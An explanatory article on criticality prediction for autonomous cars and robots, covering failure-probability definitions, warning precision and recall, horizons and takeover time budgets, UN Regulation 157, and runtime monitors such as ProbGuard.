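# Criticality prediction for autonomous systems: early warning of failures and its place in the safety case for deployment

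## What criticality prediction is and what it is for

Criticality prediction means estimating how likely an autonomous system is to have a crash, a fall or another critical event within a set time, given the current state of the system and its surroundings. A critical event is the harmful or mission-ending outcome that the predictor is designed to predict. Much of the work concerns self-driving cars, mobile robots, robot arms and simulated control tasks, where a few seconds' warning can leave time to slow down, stop or call a person.

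A research group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built such a predictor for BMW's autonomous test cars. Each car had a human driver, who took control when the car asked for help or when the driver judged it safer to intervene. A disengagement is any end of automated control, whether the system or a person initiates it, and a takeover is a disengagement in which a person takes control. The group analysed around 2,500 takeovers, according to TUM's announcement of the work, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. Kuhn (2022) describes the method in a doctoral thesis on the same project, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*. The group trained a model to distinguish the ten seconds before each disengagement from ten-second stretches of successful driving. The model estimates the probability of failure for any new stretch of driving,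 and the car asks the driver to take over if that probability crosses a threshold. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) average the output of two such models. One uses camera images and detects difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. The other uses the car's own motion and detects sudden braking or swerving just before a failure.

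Suppose a car with this equipment approaches a crowded intersection. The predictor has a horizon of seven seconds, meaning it predicts that far ahead. The probability passes the threshold and a warning sounds four seconds before the driver would have had to grab the wheel, so the lead time is four seconds. A car without a driver would instead need a fallback, which is a safer behaviour to switch to after a warning, such as slowing, stopping or running a simpler controller.

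Two features of the BMW case recur in much of the field. First, the predictor learns from takeovers, and a cautious driver may take over when nothing bad would have happened. Second, according to the TUM announcement, it can recognise only the kinds of situation that the test fleet has already met. Engineers call it distribution shift when the conditions in which a predictor is used differ from those on which it was built.

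### The definition and its rivals

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, define criticality as the probability that a safety-critical event occurs within a given time step from the current state. They write it P(A | X), the probability of the event A given the state X of the system and its environment. With h for the horizon, the same quantity reads:

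criticality at time t = P(A occurs between t and t + h | X at time t)

The meanings of A and X depend on the task. Bai and colleagues use two simulated machines. For a lunar lander, A is a crash, and X contains eleven numbers, including position, speed, tilt and wind force, for the current moment and each of the previous ten. For a two-legged walker, A is the body touching the ground before the walker has covered a set distance. They label every recorded state 1 if A follows within the set time and 0 otherwise. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, in three stages because states labeled 1 are so rare. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, is the estimate of criticality.

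The predicted probability means little without its time horizon. A collision within two seconds is also a collision within seven, so the probability over the longer horizon can never be lower, and a predictor with a one-year horizon might give a high value to an ordinary drive. The probability also depends on the controller. P(A | X) is the chance that this car, with this software, fails from its current situation, so a software update can change it while the road stays the same. It also depends on what X contains. A predictor with a camera and one with only a speedometer can give different probabilities for the same moment without either being wrong. Both should be calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of all the moments with a predicted criticality of 0.1 should lead to the event.

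Other authors use the word "criticality" differently. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) notes that neither the scientific literature nor industry has settled on one definition. It defines criticality as the combined risk of everyone involved in a traffic situation if the situation continues, and *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition. Criticality in this sense is a property of the whole traffic situation, and in practice physical measures serve as proxies for it. The best known is time to collision, which is three seconds for a car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second. Koopmann and colleagues use two threat numbers that relate the steering or braking a situation requires to what the vehicle can deliver.

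None of these measures is a probability, though each can help to estimate one. A car three seconds from a collision is far more likely to crash if its sensors have missed the lorry ahead than if it is about to brake. The measures can also miss dangerous situations. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the common form of time to collision is often infinite at intersections, because its simple motion model rarely predicts that two crossing vehicles will be in exactly the same place at the same instant.

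In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, criticality can mean the cost of a mistake. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the expected loss of reward if the program takes n random actions in a row, starting now, in place of those it has learned:

cost of error at time t = E[reward with the learned actions] − E[reward with n random actions from time t]

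Their example is the video game Pong. There is time to correct a wrong paddle movement while the ball is far away, but not when the ball is close, so the mistake loses a point. They use criticality to derive safety margins, the number of wrong actions a program can take before the loss grows too large.

Grushin and colleagues' measure, the expected loss of reward from taking random actions instead of learned ones, can differ widely from P(A | X). Suppose a robot walking on a narrow ledge gets a reward of 1 for crossing and 0 for falling. It crosses 999 times in 1,000 when it acts as it has learned, but only 400 times in 1,000 if it starts with three random steps. The expected loss is then 0.599, while the probability of a fall is 0.001. Once the robot has tipped too far to recover, a fall is nearly certain, but the expected loss is close to zero because no action makes a difference. An overseer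 can use the measure to judge when mistakes would matter, but would be misled by using it to judge whether the robot is about to fall.

### Prediction, detection and average rates

Predicting a failure also differs from detecting one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot's intended actions become erratic, or when a vision-language model (a program that interprets images and text together) detects that the robot is making no progress. According to the paper, Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not meant to predict them. This may be enough for a robot that fumbles a cup, but Kuhn argues that in driving, a failure that has already occurred can leave no time to restore safety.

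*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector and a predictor in one robot monitor. The detector scores the current camera image. The predictor takes the next few actions that the robot proposes, estimates how the resulting scene would register with the detector, and scores that estimate. It is meant to catch cases where everything still looks normal but the next movement will make the task fail. During training, the predictor's target for a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so its score mixes the chance of failure with how far the run has gone. The score is therefore not quite a criticality in the sense of Bai and colleagues.

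The boundary between detection and prediction depends on which event is chosen. A slipping grip is an early sign if the event is broken glass on the floor, but a failure already under way if it is a failed grasp.

Criticality prediction also differs from estimating an average failure rate. Salfner's (2010) lecture on computer systems, *Proactive Fault Management*, distinguishes online failure prediction from classical reliability theory. Online prediction uses live monitoring data to judge whether the present situation will probably lead to a failure. Reliability theory works well for long-term averages and comparisons between systems, but poorly when conditions change from minute to minute. If a fleet has one takeover per 100 hours, the average alone gives every seven-second stretch of driving the same takeover probability, about 0.00002. A useful predictor gives values near zero for almost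 every stretch and high values for a few. If it is calibrated, its mean output over all the driving still equals the base rate, which is the share of moments in which a critical event is coming.

### The four outcomes of a warning

The predictor warns if the probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives no warning. In either case a critical event may or may not be coming, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, about 194 hours of driving is split into 100,000 stretches of seven seconds, and a critical event occurs in 100 of them.

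| | Critical event coming | No critical event coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,079 |
| Silence | 20 misses | 98,901 correct silences | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of critical events that the predictor warned of, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7 per cent. The false-alarm rate sounds very different depending on how it is stated. It is 1 per cent of safe moments (999 out of 99,900), or about five unneeded warnings an hour. Westhofen and colleagues call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for the share of safe moments without a warning, which is 99 per cent in the table. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here because a predictor that never warned would score 99.9 per cent, higher than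 the 99.0 per cent of the predictor in the table.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is one in a thousand in the table but often much higher in data sets for training and evaluation. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues had 14 hours of driving in their data set. The ten seconds before each of BMW's 2,500 takeovers add up to about seven hours, so roughly half of the data seems to have led up to a takeover. At that base rate, the predictor in the table would have a precision of almost 99 per cent, with the same recall and the same false alarms per safe moment.

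Counting correct and false warnings becomes harder once the machine acts on them. If a robot stops after a warning and no collision follows, the record alone may not show whether the stop prevented a collision or interrupted a safe trip. One way to avoid this problem is to run the predictor in shadow mode, where it operates in service and its warnings are logged but don't affect the machine.

### Where a predictor can serve

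A predictor can help engineers choose tests before release. Critical situations are rare in ordinary driving, so engineers search simulations for the situations that bring the system closest to failure. Westhofen and colleagues describe how a criticality metric can guide this search. If the predictor misses a dangerous situation, that situation may go untested and the fault behind it may reach the road, while a false alarm wastes a test run.

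During operation, a predictor can trigger a response, and Liu and colleagues list stopping, replanning, switching to a fallback and asking a person for help. If the predictor misses an event, the machine runs into it unprotected. A false alarm causes a needless stop or takeover, which can itself be a hazard in traffic. Salfner warns that in computing, acting on predictions that are frequently wrong can reduce the time a system is available.

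After a trip, a predictor can pick out the recorded moments worth reviewing. Grushin and colleagues describe an analyst who has to find the few decisions that mattered in a record of thousands or even millions of steps. A miss here means an instructive moment goes unseen, perhaps permanently if nobody keeps the recording, while a false alarm uses some storage and a reviewer's time. Such false alarms do little harm, and Westhofen and colleagues accept metrics that flag too much as a first filter for data. They say a metric used inside a driving function may need some guarantee that it will not flag safe situations.

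When software is put to a new use, the consequences of its errors can change. Nefedov (2026), in *Context is king*, gives an example from Avride, a maker of delivery robots where he heads autonomous delivery. The robots send a camera snapshot to the cloud every few seconds, and a vision-language model tags unusual scenes, such as an active crime scene or fresh wet cement. At first Avride used the tags only to decide which recordings to keep. Later it also used them to send live alerts to its remote assistants. Nefedov says it did so because the filter had proved exceptionally accurate, but he gives no figures, and accurate filtering would not by itself show that alerts reach an assistant in time. Avride's tagging is related to criticality prediction but is not an example of it, because the tags mark a scene as unusual or sensitive without giving the probability of a failure within a set time.

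### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is used to judge whether a machine is safe enough to go into service. It makes one main claim, for instance that a delivery robot is acceptably safe on the pavements of one district at walking speed. Narrower claims support the main one. Each covers a single hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian or rolling off a kerb, and rests on tests, analyses and service records. The evidence has to apply to the stated use, so tests on dry summer pavements do little to support a claim that the robot is safe on ice.

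Westhofen and colleagues think a developer can support such an argument by using criticality metrics to measure how far a safeguard lowers the danger of a hazardous situation. They also want the measurement to be repeatable, because a regulator may need to reproduce it. Koopmann and colleagues worry about how much a developer may claim from the numbers. A developer can report that a rule such as always keeping five metres from other road users lowers the measured danger on average, but cannot claim on that basis that the car can cope with icy roads, because the rule does nothing for a car that skids with nobody near.

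Developers can overclaim for a predictor in the same way. High recall is evidence that the predictor warns of most failures, but to claim that the robot will hit fewer pedestrians, the developer also needs evidence that the robot can stop within the warning's lead time and that its needless stops do not put other people at risk.

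## Defining the critical event, the horizon and the response

A warning makes a machine safer only if someone or something can still act on it, so a designer should choose the response before settling the event or the horizon. Let r be the time the response needs to take effect, counted from the warning, and h the horizon. A warning that comes less than r before the event is too late, and the predictor does not look further ahead than h, so useful warnings fall in this range:

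r ≤ lead time ≤ h

If a car needs five seconds to hand control to its driver and brake, a predictor with a three-second horizon cannot help, however accurate it is.

The same limit applies to training data. Kuhn's model for BMW learned from the ten seconds before each disengagement. If the response takes four seconds, a warning could have helped only during the first six. A model can still score well by recognising the last four seconds, when the car may already be swerving or braking hard.

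### Choosing the event

Engineers can choose among several kinds of critical event, which differ in how often they occur, how clearly they can be labeled and how closely they correlate with harm.

| Event | How often it occurs | How clear the label is | How closely it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Very rarely | Clear in most cases | Very closely, though a scraped bumper and a death both count |
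| Near miss | More often than collisions | Depends on a cut-off that the engineer picks | Fairly closely if the cut-off is strict |
| Disengagement | Often in test fleets | Exact time, but often an unclear reason | Loosely |
| Task failure | Often while a robot is still learning | Clear if the task has a defined end | Loosely, since a failed grasp usually hurts nobody |
| Breach of a traffic rule | Often for minor rules | Clear for a speed limit, disputable for "due care" | Unevenly |

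Most people want a safety case to rule out collisions, but a fleet may record too few of them to train a model. Near misses are the obvious substitute, but they need a cut-off. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers the approval of cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, contains one that an engineer could use. It defines an imminent collision risk as a situation that leads to a collision unless the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more, and it treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A car's log already holds its braking demands, so this label takes almost no extra work to collect.

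Cut-offs on different measures can classify the same approach to an obstacle differently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from automated cars and describes a dispute of this kind. One group of researchers judged a takeover good if the minimum time to collision was long, but another objected that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly. If a car brakes hard and early and stops far from the obstacle, a label based on braking flags it and a label based on time to collision does not. The reverse is true if the car brakes gently and stops just short of the obstacle.

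Disengagements are far more common. BMW's project had about 2,500 takeovers, and Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 disengagements that four manufacturers reported. But many disengagements have little to do with danger. Under the United Nations regulation, the driver can override the system at any time, and the car must prompt the driver to take over if he unbuckles his seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second or switches on the indicator. It must also do so before a motorway exit if the automation cannot continue there.

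Even in a test car, a takeover label partly reflects the driver's preference. One driver takes over because the car follows a lorry too closely for her comfort, while another lets it continue. A predictor trained on data from both learns the drivers' preferences along with the car's weaknesses. Engineers can reduce the problem by recording who ended automated control and why. They can also simulate the same situation without the driver's intervention to see whether a collision follows, although the result depends on how the simulator models other road users, who might also have braked.

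Task failures and rule breaches matter when a machine can do the wrong thing without hitting anything. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars highway missions that required them to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach a goal before a budget ran out. They injected faults into the high-level commands, so that a car might skip a checkpoint while driving smoothly. With no monitor, the cars completed 44 per cent of their missions and entered a restricted region in 31 per cent of runs. Three monitors that checked only for local driving danger, such as a collision, detected none of the mission faults.

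Those monitors may have worked as intended, since they were not designed to flag skipped checkpoints. A developer has to match the critical event to the claim in the safety case. A collision predictor, for example, adds little to a claim that a robot stays out of a hospital's operating theatres.

### The responses, from cheap to costly

The least disruptive response is to slow down a little or leave more room. A car that slows from 25 to 20 m/s (90 to 72 km/h) shortens its stopping distance under gentle braking from 104 to 67 metres and loses ten seconds per kilometre. Because the delay is so small, the car can respond to weak evidence, and many of its warnings can be wrong without causing much inconvenience.

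The next response is to switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. Tsai and Hariri trace this arrangement to the Simplex architecture, a 1990s design in which a high-performance controller drives and a verified baseline controller takes over when safety conditions are under threat. The switch is quick, but the baseline drives less well and has to receive control while it can still recover.

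Relying on a remote operator takes staff time and adds delay, because the vehicle has to transmit its images and the operator has to notice the request, understand the scene and decide. A delivery robot at walking pace, like Avride's, can stop on the pavement and wait for an answer. A car at 25 m/s covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so on a fast road a remote operator is better suited to questions that can wait until the car has stopped, such as how to get round a blocked lane.

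A takeover by the driver relies on someone who is already in the vehicle but may be slow, distracted or asleep. It also takes away the driver's freedom to do something else.

The most disruptive response is a full stop. Under the United Nations regulation, if the driver has not responded, the minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The car must not move off again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the automation until the next engine start. A stop in a live lane can also endanger the people behind.

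A disruptive response can be quick. An emergency stop from 25 m/s takes less than four seconds, and some drivers need longer than that just to touch the controls.

### A time budget at 25 metres per second

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs this much time and distance to stop:

time = v / a

distance = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 25 m/s takes 8.3 seconds and 104 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s². If it brakes hard at 7 m/s², it takes 3.6 seconds and 45 metres, provided the road offers enough grip. If the car takes half a second to detect the problem and issue the warning, it travels another 12.5 metres.

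If the response depends on a driver, the takeover time must also be added. Liang and colleagues count it from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10 per cent down. They cite a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. For the 1,143 takeovers that manufacturers reported, they calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the lower figure is a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

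Averages also don't show the long tail of slow drivers. In one experiment in the review, the median was 3.5 seconds but the slowest driver took 6.7. Response times also depend on traffic. In another experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on an emptier road and 3.52 in dense traffic.

The table below adds these pieces together for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s, assuming that sensing takes half a second and the car does not slow until braking begins.

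| Who brakes, and how hard | Distance to standstill | Time to standstill | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 7 m/s² | 57 m | 4.1 s | 2.3 s |
| Car, 3 m/s² | 117 m | 8.8 s | 4.7 s |
| Driver after 2.72 s, 7 m/s² | 125 m | 6.8 s | 5.0 s |
| Driver after 2.72 s, 3 m/s² | 185 m | 11.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Driver after 6.7 s, 7 m/s² | 225 m | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| Driver after 6.7 s, 3 m/s² | 284 m | 15.5 s | 11.4 s |

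The lead time of 4.7 seconds, which includes the half-second for sensing, is the time the car would take to cover 117 metres at an unchanged 25 m/s. Coming to a standstill takes longer because the car slows as it brakes, but it only has to stop before it reaches the obstacle. If the event will happen at a fixed time, the lead time must cover the full time to standstill. For example, if a failing computer will stop steering the car in six seconds, braking does not postpone the failure, and the car has to reach standstill within those six seconds.

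A seven-second horizon, as in BMW's predictor, would be long enough for an average driver who brakes hard but slightly too short for one who brakes gently. It would be too short for a driver who is slow to respond, whether they brake hard or gently. The comparison is rough because BMW's horizon ends at a takeover, and any collision would have come later.

### How much time to give a driver

The first touch of the brake or wheel is only the start of the driver's work, since the driver still has to steer or slow the car. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget, which runs from the request until the car reaches the limit of what its automation can handle, into two parts:

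time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Across ten studies, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. One experiment compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and four was the shortest that met the researchers' limit on collisions.

Seven seconds is a common budget in the literature, but at least two of the studies in the review suggest that it is too short for many drivers. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, but they deserve some caution because in eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Such a study can show that more time helped, but not when additional time stops helping.

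A takeover request can probably come too early. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They also react more slowly when they have time to spare. In a 2024 experiment, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds when drivers had a budget of three seconds to take over to 3.47 seconds when they had eleven, so the slower reaction used 1.4 of the eight extra seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long, though they describe this relationship only qualitatively. They propose adapting the budget to the driver and the situation, which would require a second predictor to estimate how long each driver will take.

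### The timing rules in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, while the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It must escalate the demand within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts the minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, although it may start immediately after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

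For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. If the car holds 25 m/s for the ten seconds, it travels 250 metres, then another 78 while braking. It must therefore issue the demand about 328 metres before the event, which is 13 seconds away at that speed. At 130 km/h, the distance grows to about 524 metres. The car can shorten both distances by slowing down during the ten seconds, which the regulation permits.

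When the event is unexpected, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car has to demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem, and the driver may get far less than ten seconds. The automation therefore keeps driving during the transition and has to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision becomes imminent. A manufacturer could use a seven-second predictor to make such a car slow down or issue the demand earlier, but could not rely on the driver to prevent the collision.

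The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* summarises a 2025 supplement on restart terminology and lane changes. A UN vehicle standards forum approved a separate regulation for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

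### An experiment with the horizon

Tsai and Hariri directly tested how far ahead a monitor should look. Before each command takes effect, their monitor simulates the car and its mission for a set number of steps, assuming the command stays the same. If any simulated step breaks a safety limit or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and the car falls back to cautious lane following at lower speed. The monitor outputs a yes or no rather than a criticality in the sense of a probability, but choosing its horizon raises the same problem.

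The experiments covered horizons of one, two, four, six and eight steps, first with faulty commands and then with normal ones. In the table, the false-rejection rate is the share of workable commands that the monitor rejected when there were no faults.

| Horizon in steps | Missions completed, with faults | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run, with faults | False-rejection rate | Missions completed, no faults |
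|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 16.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 15.36 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 5.19 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 5.52 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 5.46 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With a horizon of one step, the monitor detected 97 per cent of the faults, but the cars completed barely half of their missions. Tsai and Hariri explain that a monitor with a short horizon reacts too late, when the mission is already hard to rescue. A monitor that checked only the current state did worse. It triggered about 30 fallbacks per run, and the cars completed no more missions than they did without any monitor.

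The reliability of the figures depends on the number of runs, which Tsai and Hariri do not state for either part of the horizon experiment. Their main comparison used 108 runs per method, built on three random seeds, and the success rates with faults are consistent with the same number. If that part did use 108 runs per horizon, going from two steps to four rescued about 20 missions, which is unlikely to be chance, while the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 is a single run. The fault-free part seems much smaller, since its success rates and average fallback counts are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per horizon. If so, the monitor triggered nine fallbacks in total at four steps, nine at six and two at eight, and the rise in false rejections from 0.01 to 0.11 and the drop back to 0.02 could easily be noise.

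Tsai and Hariri prefer four steps as the best compromise between mission success, fallbacks, false rejections and computing time, but their figures do not support choosing four steps over eight. Mission success was about the same at eight steps as at four when there were faults (0.73 against 0.72) and higher when there were none (1.00 against 0.83), with a false-rejection rate of 0.02 against 0.08. Four steps had slightly fewer fallbacks with faults, 5.19 against 5.46 per run. It also detected more faults, but detection was highest at one step, where the cars completed the fewest missions. The safer conclusion is that one or two steps were too few in this simulator and that the results do not establish a ranking of the longer horizons. A developer also cannot apply the four-step horizon to a real car, because Tsai and Hariri do not give the length of a step in seconds.

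They also examined 30 runs in which the mission failed despite the monitor. The fallback had started in all 30 but did not prevent the failure. Detection was late or absent in only nine of them, while 21 took place in dense traffic, where a car that slows down and keeps to its lane has few ways to escape. A more capable fallback would probably have saved more of those missions than a longer horizon would have.

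## Choosing the signal the warning is computed from

A long prediction horizon helps only if the predictor can measure a signal that changes well before the event. Engineers have computed warnings from the positions and speeds of road users, predicted futures, the ratings a learned controller gives its own actions, and the internal activity of a robot's neural network. The choice of signal limits the lead time and determines which failures the predictor will miss.

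### Physical measures

Time to collision divides the distance between two road users by the speed at which it is shrinking:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time to collision is calculated from the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed, both of which a car's sensors supply. The calculation takes almost no computing power, and the result is itself a lead time, provided that nobody changes speed. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s, a warning at three seconds would be early enough if the car brakes hard by itself, since it needs 2.3 seconds, but too late for an average driver, who needs about five.

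The formula misses the danger of following too closely at the same speed. Two cars that are 5 metres apart and both travelling at 25 m/s have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite, the safest possible score. Suppose the front car brakes at 7 m/s² and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later. By the time the rear car starts to brake, the time to collision has dropped to 1.2 seconds, and the cars touch 1.7 seconds after the front car began to slow. No cut-off on time to collision could have given a warning before the front car braked, because the time to collision was infinite until then, even though the gap was already dangerously short.

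Other measures cover this case. Time headway, the gap divided by the rear car's speed, is only 0.2 seconds here. A safe-distance rule requires a gap that lets the rear car stop in time if the front car brakes hard, which here would be at least 12.5 metres, assuming equal brakes and a half-second delay. But both measures also flag every tailgater on a motorway, most of whom don't crash, because neither includes information about whether the front car will brake.

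Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* that existing measures of criticality depend too much on the scenario. One set of distance measures, SACRED, was designed for motorways, and other researchers had to add three more measures to cover city streets. Gamerdinger and colleagues define criticality as how necessary it is for a car to perceive a particular road user to avoid a dangerous situation, so each pedestrian or vehicle is assessed separately.

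The table gives each measure's precision and recall for pedestrians in simulated crashes from DeepAccident, a synthetic data set. The measures were judged against the researchers' labels of which pedestrians were critical.

| Measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Time to accident, counted from the start of an evasive manoeuvre | 0.09 | 0.97 |
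| SACRED | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| The new pedestrian measure | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Time to collision has a recall of only 0.03 for pedestrians, but this figure depends on how road users are labelled. Gamerdinger and colleagues use two methods. One labels a road user critical only if time to collision and two other measures all flag it, so time to collision would have a recall of 1 by construction. The pedestrian figures therefore seem to rest on the other method, which also counts pedestrians who could reach the car's future path if they turned towards it, though most presumably never do. Time to collision assumes that everyone keeps moving as before, so it leaves out nearly all the people who would be in danger only if they changed direction. The low recall reflects this, and does not mean that time to collision misses 97 per cent of collisions with pedestrians.

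The new measure draws a zone around each pedestrian much as the label does, which partly explains its higher recall. The same paper reports still better results for a classifier trained on the labels, with precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.94 across all road users. Those figures are probably inflated too, because the researchers chose the classifier's decision threshold using the test data.

Because of these differences, an engineer has to choose a measure that suits the particular use. Westhofen and colleagues describe a method for this in their review. The engineer works out what the application requires, then compares each measure's properties with those requirements. Time to collision may meet the requirements for emergency braking on a motorway, but it probably doesn't meet those for a delivery robot among schoolchildren.

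None of these measures uses information about the machine's software. If a car's planning program freezes on a straight, empty road, every physical measure stays at its safest value until the car starts to drift.

### Simulated futures and reachable states

An engineer can estimate criticality directly by simulating many futures from the current state and counting how many contain the event:

criticality ≈ futures with the event / futures simulated

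If 12 of 1,000 simulations of the next seven seconds end in a collision, the estimated collision probability is 0.012. The simulation needs the state of the scene and a model of the car, its controller and everyone nearby. Because the controller is simulated too, the estimate can reflect a software fault that physical measures miss, as long as the simulated controller has the same fault.

Estimating a small collision probability requires many runs. If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from N independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is 0.01, 100 runs have a 37 per cent chance of containing no collision. With 10,000 runs the standard error falls to 0.001, but those runs amount to more than 19 hours of simulated driving, which a computer in the car would have to finish in a fraction of a second. Tsai and Hariri's monitor avoids this computation by simulating only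 one future.

Running more simulations does not correct a wrong model. If the simulated drivers never run a red light, the estimate leaves out that danger no matter how many futures the computer generates. The engineer can choose any prediction horizon, but the model's errors accumulate, and after ten seconds a simulated pedestrian may be on the wrong side of the street.

Reachability analysis calculates every position each road user could reach within the horizon, rather than a sample of them, and checks whether any of these zones overlap. If none do, no collision is possible within the horizon, provided that everyone stays within the assumed limits on speed and steering.

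The zones grow quickly with lead time. Gamerdinger and colleagues assume a fast walking speed of 2.8 m/s for their pedestrian measure. A pedestrian who can walk in any direction could be anywhere within 8.4 metres after three seconds and 19.6 metres after seven, so the area grows from about 220 to 1,200 square metres. On a city street, the seven-second zone would reach the car's path from almost anywhere on either pavement. The researchers shift the zone forward a little because turning round takes time, but extra lead time still brings many more false alarms. The zone can also be too small, since a child running at 5 m/s covers 15 metres in three seconds, nearly twice the assumed distance.

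A zone also doesn't show how likely a collision is. Someone waiting at a bus stop triggers the same warning as someone stepping off the kerb if both are within reach of the car.

Computing time also matters. Gamerdinger and colleagues describe an earlier model, for cars travelling at up to 20 m/s, that needs more than 200 seconds of calculation in advance, and they judge it unsuitable for real use. That judgement seems harsh if a manufacturer can do the calculation once and store the result, but fair if every change of load or road surface requires a new one.

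### A learned model of what happens next

When no good simulator is available, engineers can learn the probabilities from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this for agents in which a large language model chooses the actions, and for self-driving cars. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert lists yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another in the recorded runs. The runs contain 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen", and 31 of them lead to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of that step is about 17 per cent. The complete table of these probabilities defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next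 state depends only on the present one.

From the table, the monitor can calculate the chance u(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 in the unsafe state itself and 0 once the task has ended safely. For every other state it is an average over the possible next states:

u(s) = Σ P(next state | s) × u(next state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely 60 per cent of the time and leaves the kitchen 40 per cent of the time. Once away, it returns in time with a probability of 0.8 and breaks the ten-minute rule with a probability of 0.2. Then:

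u(kitchen) = 0.4 × u(away)

u(away) = 0.2 + 0.8 × u(kitchen)

The solution u, the chance of failure, is 0.12 in the kitchen and 0.29 outside it. The monitor uses the chance of staying safe, 1 − u, which drops from 0.88 to 0.71 when the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor intervenes at the kitchen door, well before the ten minutes are up.

This quantity covers the whole remaining run rather than a fixed horizon, so it differs slightly from criticality as Bai and colleagues define it. It suits tasks that end, because in an endless run the chance of staying safe would fall to zero if the robot could always reach the unsafe state from its current one. Applying the transition table for a fixed number of steps would restore the fixed horizon.

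In driving scenarios, Wang and Wei report warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a breach of traffic law or a collision, at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. These are maximums, so a designer's time budget cannot assume that every warning will come that early. In household tasks, when the monitor prompted the language model to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65 per cent and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as it had without the monitor. With the strictest setting, which halted the agent, unsafe behaviour fell by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The calculations took about a tenth of a second in the driving scenarios and less than half that in the household tasks.

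The model can use only the facts on the expert's list. Unless one of them records elapsed time, a robot that has been away for nine minutes has the same state in the model as one that has just left.

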